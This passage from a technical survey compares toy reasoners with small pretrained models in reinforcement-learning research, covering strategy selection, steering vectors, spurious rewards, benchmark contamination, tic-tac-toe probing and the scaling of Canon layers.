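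A second experiment varied the pretraining data. The model saw problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in zoos, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in schools. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The model didn't learn to solve longer problems in the second setting if that setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. At 1%, it improved even on problems with 20 operations, although pretraining had included only two-operation problems in that setting.

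### Which habit wins

Real pretraining data usually contain several ways to solve the same problem, and reinforcement learning may favour some of them over others. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied the letter puzzle, examined this in *Echo Chamber*. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on open collections of mathematical text, plus up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use computer code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 use ordinary language.

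When the researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, the models quickly came to use only one format. In a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets, this happened within the first pass through the problems and coincided with the largest rise in pass@1. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end.

Reinforcement learning usually amplified the format in which the model was most accurate, but it can also amplify a less accurate one. One model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, then switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. Another model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, started with similar shares and was also more accurate in the TinyGSM format, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up with lower accuracy.

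Which format took over also depended on model size. With the same data, the 150-million-parameter model ended up using TinyGSM's code, while the 1-billion-parameter model ended up using ordinary language, which had been its rarest format at the start. A researcher extrapolating from the smaller model would have correctly predicted that one format would take over in the larger one, but would have picked the wrong format.

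Selection doesn't explain all the improvement. A model trained on TinyGSM alone had only one format available, and it still improved. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, one of the larger models also rose from 33.4% to 43.6% on MATH-500, a harder set of problems that this training didn't include. Zhao and colleagues point out that models whose pretraining data contained problems resembling those in MATH gained the most, so the improvement still depended on the pretraining data.

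Chess makes such selection easier to study because an engine or a known solution can identify the right move at each position. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on written search traces, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. The 5% threshold isn't very strict, though, because a move with a 4% chance will turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. The models' prediction error after pretraining predicted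 their pass@1 after reinforcement learning well, and a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same relationship.

### How far one account covers the results

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the general question has no answer until one specifies the state of the base model. Two measurements describe that state. One is whether the model can carry out each step of a solution when someone else arranges the steps. The other is how often it produces a complete solution by itself. Qu distinguishes three cases, and the studies above fit them fairly well:

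| State of the base model | Expected effect of reinforcement learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the steps and sometimes completes the solution | Higher pass@1, little change at large k | Arithmetic with up to 10 operations |
| Knows the steps but rarely completes the solution | New combinations, if some attempts succeed | Merged steps in the grammar; arithmetic with 11 to 14 operations |
| Lacks some of the steps | Little or no gain without further teaching | A setting that made up 0.1% of pretraining or less |

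The condition in the second row matters because, in Qu's experiments on three small language models, some models that could perform every step reliably still failed to improve. They never sampled a complete solution, so they never earned a reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps gave reinforcement learning enough successes to build on.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) disguised arithmetic modulo 11 behind arbitrary symbols and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve it by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. They then trained the models on longer problems with reinforcement learning. Models taught only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%, while those taught both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which problem. No model acquired a method it hadn't been taught.

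The apparent contradiction with the grammar results may arise because the tasks differ in how far the new strategy is from the old ones. A merged contraction joins two steps that the model already performs in sequence, while working backwards requires a different sequence. The length of training may matter too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, while merged steps in the grammar began to rise only around iteration 5,000. The steps aren't directly comparable between the two studies, but a short run could miss a change that comes late. Allen-Zhu similarly says that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing reasoning but that prolonged training can expand it.

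What a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on the training problems as well as the base model's skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately became good at each but usually failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough to solve the combined tasks. In the symbol-rewriting grammar, solutions that apply one rule per line were too long to earn a reward on the harder problems, so the training directly favoured shortcuts. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so both invalid shortcuts and valid merged steps could earn it.

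The outcome therefore depends on what pretraining supplied, whether the model ever samples a rewarded combination, and whether the training problems call for one. This account could become impossible to refute, since after any success one can say that the ingredients must have been there. Qu tries to avoid this by requiring both measurements before reinforcement learning begins. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as an ingredient. In the grammar, a researcher who counted only contractions would have wrongly expected the control model to learn to merge as well as the one pretrained at ρ = 2. For a pretrained model solving ordinary mathematics problems, there is no known list of rules to start from, and a valid breakdown into steps is much harder to obtain.

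## What small pretrained models bring to reinforcement learning

Researchers who doubt that toy reasoners resemble language models can instead train a small pretrained model with reinforcement learning. Such a model already has language and many skills from pretraining. For example, GPT-2-small got the number embeddings it needed for addition from pretraining, and Qwen got at least part of its ability to check its answers in Countdown. A model with a few billion parameters is still small enough to train many times, and anyone can probe and ablate it.

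A small pretrained model is still a stand-in for frontier reasoning models. Claims that it predicts what happens in them need evidence, just as they would for a model trained from scratch on a toy task.

### Circuits that recur across sizes

The most direct evidence of this kind concerns models before any reinforcement learning. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only behaviour in larger ones, up to 12 billion. Pythia's developers had published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training, so Tigges and colleagues could see when each circuit formed.

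The researchers chose four simple tasks. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the others, it should choose a verb that agrees with its subject, a pronoun that fits a name, or an end year later than a start year. For each model and snapshot, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they fed misleading activations through all the others.

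The circuit for the "Mary" task has three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" or suppresses "John". Ablating the heads for one step usually did more than half the damage of ablating everything that could feed into the same place. This held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The name-copying heads also appeared at about the same point in training in all of them, after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model kept solving the task.

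So these models match in their algorithm, in the kinds of component that carry it out, and in how they develop during training. That is a closer match than anyone has shown between a toy reasoner and a pretrained model. But Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models can do, and all but the weakest model ended up about equally good at them, whereas people use reinforcement learning on problems where size makes a large difference. The researchers warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. They also studied only one model family and no post-training, so their result can't show whether reinforcement learning changes a small model the same way it changes a large one.

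### A direction that exists before backtracking does

Backtracking is a good test of what post-training adds, because base models rarely do it and reasoning models do it constantly. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. They used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it writes:

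$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{a}_{\text{overall}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is an average activation at layer 10. The first average covers tokens roughly 8 to 13 positions before the fine-tuned model changed course, and the second covers its reasoning in general. Ward and colleagues then recomputed v by running the same reasoning text through the base model.

Adding the base model's vector to the fine-tuned model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The vector worked about as well as the one from the fine-tuned model, and the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction). Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The logit lens showed that the base model's vector doesn't simply raise the score of "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the fine-tuned model learned to act on.

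Ward and colleagues call this an existence proof, which is about right. The direction was often active where no backtracking followed, and sometimes absent where backtracking did occur. Adding random noise also produced some extra backtracking, though less than the vector did. The base model was reading reasoning that another model had written, so the result shows that it detects some cue in that text, but not that the cue would arise while it solved a problem by itself. The study also tested only one reasoning model, which had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1 rather than through reinforcement learning.

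### Rebuilding a trained model from its base

Two researchers who had worked with Ward also contributed to a larger study, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). In it, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to reproduce the performance of reasoning models by steering their base models. They used nine pairs of base and reasoning models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, four with distillation (fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning) and one with both.

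Their method first uses an algorithm to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories according to that model's activations, and a language model names the categories. The researchers then train one steering vector per category for the base model. Finally, both models predict the next token of the same text. If the predictions match, the hybrid writes that token. Otherwise, the reasoning model's activations select a category, and the base model writes the token with that category's vector added.

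The researchers measured how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, for example, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 71.5%, its reinforcement-trained version 93.4% and the hybrid 90.7%, so the hybrid recovered 88% of the gain. Recovery averaged 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but their scores average 11% only if the mixed model is included, and about 8% for the four distilled pairs alone. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model *when* to use operations it already has, while distillation installs new ones. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that a base model had the cue for backtracking but steering alone couldn't make it backtrack.

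Control experiments support part of the conclusion. In the two reinforcement-trained pairs the researchers tested, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did unaided, so the vectors do have a specific effect. But the reasoning model runs alongside the base model the whole time, and the researchers trained the vectors to make the base model produce the reasoning model's next tokens. The hybrid therefore shows that the base model can carry out a step when given a hint about which kind comes next, but not that it has a separate, ready-made mechanism for each category.

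The average of 76% also hides a pattern that matters for anyone who works with small models. These are the figures for the reinforcement-trained pairs:

| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other problems from the MATH collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| 7 billion | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| 32 billion | 94% | 60% | 49% |

On the two harder sets, steering recovers about 93% of the gap in the two smaller models but only about 52% in the two larger ones, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. A researcher who tested only the smaller models would conclude that reinforcement learning teaches almost nothing except timing. In the larger models, about half of the improvement remains unexplained. It might come from new operations, or from long sequences of steps that steering with a handful of vectors can't coordinate. The smaller models also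 gained less from reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the smallest rose from 27% to 37%, while the largest rose from 61% to 96%, so steering had much more improvement to reproduce in the largest model.

All four reinforcement-trained pairs start from Qwen2.5 models. This doesn't undermine the contrast with distillation, because the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model appears in both groups. But reinforcement learning may not reuse as much in other model families, since Qwen models are known to respond to it in unusual ways.

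### Gains from rewards that carry no information

The clearest reason for caution about Qwen is that it can improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under such rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math also improved when the reward depended only on the answer's format, or even favoured wrong answers.

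Random rewards carry no information about which solutions are right, so Shao and colleagues explain the improvement through clipping, which limits how far one round of updates in GRPO and similar methods can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 2% can rise to 2.4% or fall to 1.6%. A token at 90% can fall to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so over many updates these uneven limits could favour whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which presumably helps it with mathematics. A model whose usual style is less useful would gain nothing from the same process.

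Other researchers doubt that clipping bias alone explains the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes an argument that the bias is too small to provide a signal and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely a model spreads its choices. It also notes that Qwen-Math is highly sensitive to prompt wording, and that an earlier experiment left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. If a prompt lowers the starting score, the apparent gain from training can be large.

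*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) suggests that a model's family matters less than the state of the particular model. When two starting models received the same answers and the same random rewards, one changed more than the other. The researchers also trained an OLMo-2 model on prompts made of random tokens, and its progress depended on whether the prompts included an instruction about mathematics. They suggest that random rewards can strengthen a useful behaviour if the prompt already brings it out some of the time.

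### Test problems the model may already know

The third explanation for these gains, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) by Wu and colleagues, is that benchmark problems had leaked into Qwen2.5's pretraining text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, which could not have been in any model's training data. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on these problems. The large improvements from random rewards also mostly disappear on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of Qwen2.5-Math.

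The three explanations are compatible. Clipping could make a model use its most common style even more often, and that style could make it more likely to recall a memorised answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* similarly proposes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

Leaked problems also make earlier results harder to interpret. Two of the three test sets in Venhoff and colleagues' experiments come from the MATH collection, which has been public for years, and eight of their nine pairs start from a Qwen2.5 model. If a vector helps the base model recall an answer, the recovery score counts that as reasoning. A program can generate unlimited new Countdown puzzles, so leakage can't explain why Qwen gained more than Llama on that task.

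A toy reasoner won't have been trained on its test problems unless its researcher made a mistake, but whether Qwen could have been trained on a new benchmark depends on when the benchmark was published.

### Tic-tac-toe: better moves without new concepts

Researchers can also avoid leaked answers by using a game that a program can solve completely. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (October 2026), Nagar and Tan used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so they could label every one with its best moves. Before this training, the models chose a best move in at most 8% of cases, even when the researchers forced them to use the right answer format. Afterward, they did so in 27% to 76% of cases.

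To find out what had changed inside the model, Nagar and Tan then trained probes at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to write. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes for whose turn it is and how far the game has progressed scored 1.000 both before and after training. Probes for harder concepts, including the strategic situation (for instance, whether the player must block), scored between about 0.69 and 0.86 beforehand and changed by no more than 0.005. However, the stage of the game became more prominent in the middle layers of the larger Qwen model, where activations separated early, middle and late positions much more strongly than before. They never sorted clearly by strategy.

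Weaknesses in the models' play are consistent with this. Rotating or reflecting a board doesn't change the game, yet the larger Qwen model chose the corresponding move only 57% of the time. Its best score fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board in characters instead of describing it in words.

Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning taught the models to make better use of information in the prompt, not to think strategically. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish from these measurements, because the prompt contains the whole tic-tac-toe position and even a perfect strategist would use nothing else. Thinking strategically would mean calculating from that information, which the trained model does seem to do. In positions with at least five legal moves, it found a best move 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random legal moves.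 It also did about as well on boards it had never seen in any rotation or reflection, so it hadn't just memorised positions.

The calculation may happen after the point where the researchers looked. The models write out reasoning before they move, and Nagar and Tan acknowledge that their probes would miss anything a model works out in that reasoning. Their intervention also suggests a later stage. They took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the activations at the answer position from one board to the other. Copying at layer 25 of 28 made the model switch to the other board's best move in 66 cases, while copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The chosen move is therefore present late in the network, but how the model arrives at it is still unknown.

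Even with this reservation, the study is a useful check on claims about small models. Accuracy rose from 8% to over 70%, but the concepts one would expect strategy to involve were no easier to read from the activations afterwards. Many papers would have presented such a rise as newly learned strategy.

### Twenty-nine examples

A model's size can affect whether it gains from training at all. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models on just 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered much of the reasoning performance that developers usually obtain with expensive reinforcement learning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved slightly or got worse, even though their prediction error on held-out traces fell.

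The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially when the researchers trained it with a rank-1 LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only a correction with about 0.03% as many numbers. The larger model's advantage therefore more likely came from already having most of the skill, so that 29 examples were enough to show it what to do, than from having more weights to adjust.

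Venhoff and colleagues saw a similar trend in distilled models, where steering recovered almost nothing at 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and roughly 15% to 20% at 14 and 32 billion. Both results suggest that larger base models contain more of what a reasoning model does. They involve imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and nearly all the models are from one family, so the exact size at which this changes may not carry over. But a developer who first tried the 29 traces on a 7-billion-parameter model to save compute would have dropped a method that works at 32 billion. Small pretrained models can therefore give false negatives in pilot experiments, and methods rejected that way are unlikely to be retested.

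### Logic puzzles that improve mathematics

Reinforcement learning on a small model can teach it more than the training puzzle, though the evidence so far might suggest otherwise. The best example is a May 2026 study, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on synthetic logic problems. They are a different group from the one that trained a toy model to join facts about invented entities.

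Each problem gives a shuffled list of facts and rules, such as "If Alice is abcde, then Alice is bcdef", and four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. The program builds a proof for all four, then breaks three of them by removing or altering one statement. The properties are random five-letter strings, so knowledge of the world can't help. The reward depends only on the final choice. The researchers varied the depth of the proofs and the kinds of rule. The simplest version has only "if-then" rules, and the richest adds "and", "not", "or" and "for all".

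After training on the richest version of the puzzle, with proofs up to 14 steps deep, the model's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose 10.66 points, from 49.39% to 60.05%. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 9.60 points. With training on the simplest version, the score levelled off at around 52%, even with much deeper proofs. The content of the puzzle therefore mattered as well as the amount of training. This comparison isn't possible with a toy reasoner, which has no general benchmarks to improve on.

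The researchers also ran the controls that the results on random rewards call for. All of these used the richest rules with proofs up to eight steps deep:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on new logic problems | Average on the eight benchmarks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.35% | 49.39% | – |
| Random reward | 32.17% | 48.06% | −1.33 |
| Reward for format only | 37.43% | 49.36% | −0.03 |
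| Reward for correct answers | 90.30% | 55.72% | +6.33 |
| Imitation of correct proofs | 97.30% | 24.08% | −25.31 |

Neither uninformative reward helped, so not just any training of this kind would have produced the gain. In the last row, imitating correct proofs made the model better at the puzzle than reinforcement learning did, but halved its scores on everything else. This is a reason to be careful with studies that fine-tune a pretrained model on a narrow puzzle and then draw conclusions about pretrained models, as Zhao and colleagues did with rotated and shifted letters. The fine-tuning can damage the abilities that made the model different from a toy.

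Still, Wang and colleagues' controls leave open a plausible alternative to the idea that logic training taught reasoning skills that transfer. The training may instead have revived a habit of writing more and considering more cases, which also helps with mathematics. During training with the correct reward, the model's answers to the logic problems grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens, while under both uninformative rewards they got shorter. The researchers used the version of Qwen3 that answers without extended thinking, and a thinking version of the same model exists. In the example they print, the original model stops after its first result, while the trained model writes that its first result covers too few cases and goes on to find 500 more. A control that rewards length alone, or a test with answers capped at the original length, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

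The benchmark gains were also reported only for Qwen3. Wang and colleagues repeated part of the work on Ministral3-3B, from another developer, and confirmed that the amount of training needed rises faster with depth when the rules are richer. They didn't report whether that model improved on other benchmarks.

### Errors avoided and errors introduced

Starting from a pretrained model keeps researchers from mistaking the lack of something pretraining provides, such as GPT-2-small's number embeddings, for a limit of transformers. It also lets them study whether a skill transfers to ordinary problems and whether ordinary text supplies the components that reinforcement learning later uses.

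But the researcher doesn't control what the model learned before reinforcement learning. If Qwen improves, the improvement may come from the reward, a style of writing it favours, test questions it had memorised or a mode that its developers had already trained. Attributing the other three to the reward mostly makes reinforcement learning look more effective on Qwen than it is. Using a small model adds the opposite error, because a method that needs a capable base model will appear not to work.

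Most of these errors have known remedies, some of which come from toy research. Using newly generated problems keeps leaked answers from affecting the results, and a control run with random rewards shows how much a model improves without any useful signal. Repeating the experiment on a second model family tests whether the result depends on one developer's data, and adding a second model size shows whether the effect grows or shrinks with scale. No study described here ran all eight combinations of two families, two sizes and two kinds of reward, although at these sizes they would cost little compared with a single run on a frontier model.

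## From a toy result to a large training run: Canon layers and the choice of what to test

Controls like these are affordable because the models are small. Training one 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens costs about $100,000, so a researcher with ten promising toy results has to choose which to test at that scale.

Allen-Zhu found in toy experiments that Canon layers, which are small additions to a transformer, made several skills easier to learn in models with under 100 million parameters. He then trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on web text to see whether the benefit held. These are the same runs in which almost no model could combine two facts from its prompt.

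### What a Canon layer does

An ordinary transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, even when a token needs nothing more than the word before it. A Canon layer adds a cheaper route, a learned mix of a token's vector with the vectors of the three tokens before it:

$$h'_t = \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at token t, $h_{t-i}$ is the vector i tokens before it, each $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, one per coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The weights are the same at every position in the text. Suppose one coordinate is 4 at the current token and 1, 0 and 2 at the tokens one, two and three places before it. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0.1, the mix is 2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.5. In practice, Allen-Zhu adds the mix to the original value, which gives 6.5, so the layer supplements the token's own information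 instead of replacing it.

He inserts the mix at up to four places in each transformer layer: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the MLP, and inside the MLP. Using all four increases the parameter count by only 0.07% to 0.15%. Other designers had used short-range mixing for years, but had rarely put it in most of these places. The exact weights may not matter much, since even fixed random ones gave large gains in the small models.

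Induction heads show why this could help. They rely on an earlier head to record the token just before each position. A Canon layer can record it directly, so attention only has to do the search. But Allen-Zhu warns that this example explains little of the benefit. When he put Canon in the first layer only, the small models got only a fraction of the improvement on problems with several lookups. Most of the improvement came from later layers, where he thinks Canon helps a network learn one lookup, then two, and so on.

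### The tasks that suggested it

Allen-Zhu developed the layers with five synthetic tasks, which he calls a playground for comparing architectures:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Depo | Read a shuffled list of links such as "after A comes B" and name the item k links after a given one |
| Brevo | Read a list of dependencies and list everything a given item depends on, in a workable order |
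| Capo | Memorise invented biographies, each seen only 100 times |
| Mano | Work out nested arithmetic modulo 23, such as (a × b) + (c − d) |
| Lano | Handle nested structure like that of language |

Allen-Zhu makes the models answer without a chain of thought. A model that can take four steps internally can complete 32 by writing eight such passages, but he argues that only the four internal steps reflect the architecture. He also leaves out skills better delegated to software, such as adding ten-digit numbers, and tests on much longer inputs, where results depend heavily on the random seed.

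Allen-Zhu trains on problems of every difficulty up to a maximum, so that an effect of the data isn't mistaken for a property of the network. A model trained on problems with one lookup and three lookups, but none with two, may learn the harder ones late and unpredictably, which makes it hard to compare architectures. Wang and colleagues' toy model also grokked late when its training data contained too few combinations of facts.

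He reports that on these tasks Canon improved a transformer's reasoning depth by 200% to 400%, and its breadth and the length of arithmetic it could handle by about 30%. It also helped linear models, which have a fixed-size memory. The simplest of these, gated linear attention, went from following one link to following four.

### Why a medium-sized run could not confirm it

The obvious next step was to train a moderately sized model on real text. Allen-Zhu used 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common scale in university research. At that scale, changing the random starting weights or the order of the data can move a benchmark score by 2% to 4%, and the gains from Canon layers were generally smaller than that. Tests of two-step reasoning couldn't distinguish the models either, because every model was guessing.

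Canon layers clearly improved gated linear attention when that model had no short-range mixing of its own, and transformers that had no encoding of word position. But a researcher who relied on this experiment would have had no reason to pursue Canon layers further for a standard transformer.

The gain became visible with at least ten times as many tokens and better text. Allen-Zhu changed both at once and says he can't tell which made the difference. The answer matters to anyone planning a similar test, because better text costs much less than ten times the computing power.

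### The 64 runs

Sixteen of the 64 runs compare a standard transformer of the Llama design with the same model plus Canon, in eight matched pairs. Within each pair, the data, their order, the random seed and the learning rate were identical. The other 48 runs compare linear models with and without additional Canon layers. These are the transformers' scores on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving:

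| Parameters and training tokens | Without Canon | With Canon | Gain in points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 60.6% | 62.4% | 1.8 | 28% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 53.2% | 56.1% | 2.9 | 32% |
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 44.5% | 47.0% | 2.5 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 45.5% | 46.8% | 1.3 | 37% |

The consistency of these gains is better evidence than their size, because a model's MMLU score can move by 2 or 3 points from one saved checkpoint to the next. The model with Canon had the higher average across 13 benchmarks in all eight pairs, and in each of the four settings the worst run with Canon beat the best run without it. If Canon made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of winning all eight pairs would be 1 in 256. The true chance is somewhat higher because the runs share data and a seed.

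Allen-Zhu calculated the tokens saved by finding when the model with Canon first reached the other model's final score. At 8 billion parameters, that was after about 72% of the tokens, a saving he rounds to 30%. Taking the first crossing of a jagged curve favours Canon, but smoothing the curve reduced the saving only to about 26%. The method is also biased against Canon, because the learning rate falls throughout a run and models usually improve as it gets close to zero, so a run planned to stop at 72% would probably have scored higher at that point. The estimates for the smallest model are much rougher, ranging from 21% to 46% depending on how they are calculated.

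The saving in training time is smaller than the saving in tokens, because each training step takes longer. With Allen-Zhu's original code, steps were about 13% slower, so using 30% fewer tokens cut training time by about 20% (0.7 × 1.13 ≈ 0.79). A later version of the code reduces the slowdown to 2% or 3%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of Canon, because the models with Canon use a reduced form of rotary position encoding, the method Llama models use to represent word order. This combination was chosen because it had worked better in the small models. Allen-Zhu acknowledges that the runs test both changes together, and his small-model results suggest that both contribute, but no pair of large transformer runs separates their effects.

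Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers matches Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ten benchmarks (63.6% against 63.2%) with about a fifteenth of the training tokens. But his model without Canon layers scored 62.6%, so nearly all of that efficiency comes from the training text and set-up.

### Which predictions held

| Finding in the small models | Result at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
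| Canon improves transformers | Yes, in all eight pairs |
| With Canon, gated linear attention matches the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet | Yes, to within 0.3 points on the benchmark average |
| Linear models are worse at recalling facts from the prompt | Yes, with only 500 tokens of unrelated text in between |
| Among linear models, Canon helps gated linear attention most, then Gated DeltaNet, then Mamba2 | Yes for training loss, but not always for benchmarks |
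| Linear models learn to chain lookups more slowly than transformers | Unknown, because almost every model was guessing |

The prediction about Gated DeltaNet was the riskiest. Gated linear attention adds each new item to its memory while older items fade. Gated DeltaNet reads what the memory would return, then writes only a correction. Its designers had good reason to expect this to help, and without the extra Canon layers it did beat gated linear attention at every size, by up to 1.1 points. With them, the two models had similar benchmark averages and their training curves almost coincided. Allen-Zhu concludes that the correction mechanism may mostly have been supplying short-range mixing. Gated DeltaNet still led by about a point on MMLU in the two larger sizes, and both models in these runs were versions he had improved, so the match isn't exact.

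He summarizes this conclusion as "existence is cheap; learnability is everything". An architecture may be able to express a computation that training never finds. Shen and colleagues made the same point about in-context gradient descent.

The prediction about recall clearly held. When the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text among five birth years, transformers named the right year at least 99.5% of the time, while the linear models ranged from about 72% to 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model got 68%, while both transformers stayed above 97%. Standard benchmarks did not reveal this weakness in recall, since most of these linear models matched or beat the ordinary transformer on them.

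The benchmarks do not confirm the predicted ordering of the three linear models at every size, though Allen-Zhu counts it as confirmed at all of them. At 3 billion parameters, Canon layers raised Mamba2's benchmark average by 1.2 points and Gated DeltaNet's by only 0.5. At 1.3 billion, they lowered Mamba2's MMLU score by more than 2 points. The ordering holds for training loss in every setting, so the prediction has some support.

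Other results were new, because nothing in the small models indicated that the saving would be about 30% of tokens or that models of 8 billion parameters would still be guessing on two-step questions. The small models predicted the direction of the effect much better than its size, which a developer also needs to know when deciding whether to adopt a new layer. An improvement of 200% to 400% in reasoning depth became a gain of 1 to 3 points on MMLU.

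### What the test cost and what it tested

A playground run takes 10 to 128 hours on an Nvidia H100. An 8-billion-parameter run takes about 40,000 hours on the faster H200, roughly 300 to 4,000 times as many. The 64 runs used about 1.2 million hours in total, and Allen-Zhu used about a million more to develop the linear models and make their comparison fair.

He had intended to use real pretraining to judge the playground, but because of the difference in cost he now thinks that small synthetic tasks are the better way to tell architectures apart, and that a large run showing no difference often isn't sensitive enough. The failed confirmation at 1.3 billion parameters supports him. But anyone could use the same argument to dismiss a large run that fails to confirm a toy finding. It is convincing here only because longer runs later showed the gain. Without such runs, a researcher would have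 to state in advance how large an effect the experiment could detect, and accept the negative result if that effect didn't appear.

Allen-Zhu also tested his own prediction, and he chose the tasks, the recipe and the benchmarks. He has published the code and the results for all 64 models, and the weights of the 16 transformers, so others can check much of the work. But he added the Gated DeltaNet experiments to a later version of the playground paper, and the current version already mentions preliminary results from the larger runs. The papers therefore don't establish that he made every prediction before seeing any large-scale results. Developers of two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, have since added short-range mixing at some of the same places. That suggests other people find it useful, but neither case independently repeats the comparison.

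Most importantly, the prediction concerns an architecture, not a circuit. The researcher builds Canon into both the small model and the large one, so the only question is whether it helps. A circuit such as the Clock has to develop again from different data, which may lead to a different solution. The 64 runs show that a change which helps small networks learn synthetic tasks also helps large ones learn from text. Allen-Zhu measured what the large models could do but did not look for matching computations inside them. The success of Canon is therefore only weak evidence that other researchers' toy circuits will turn up in language models.

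### Starting a language model from cellular automata

Another way to test whether toy training is relevant to language is to continue training the resulting model on text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, with models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters. This is not the group that located Qwen's check in Countdown.

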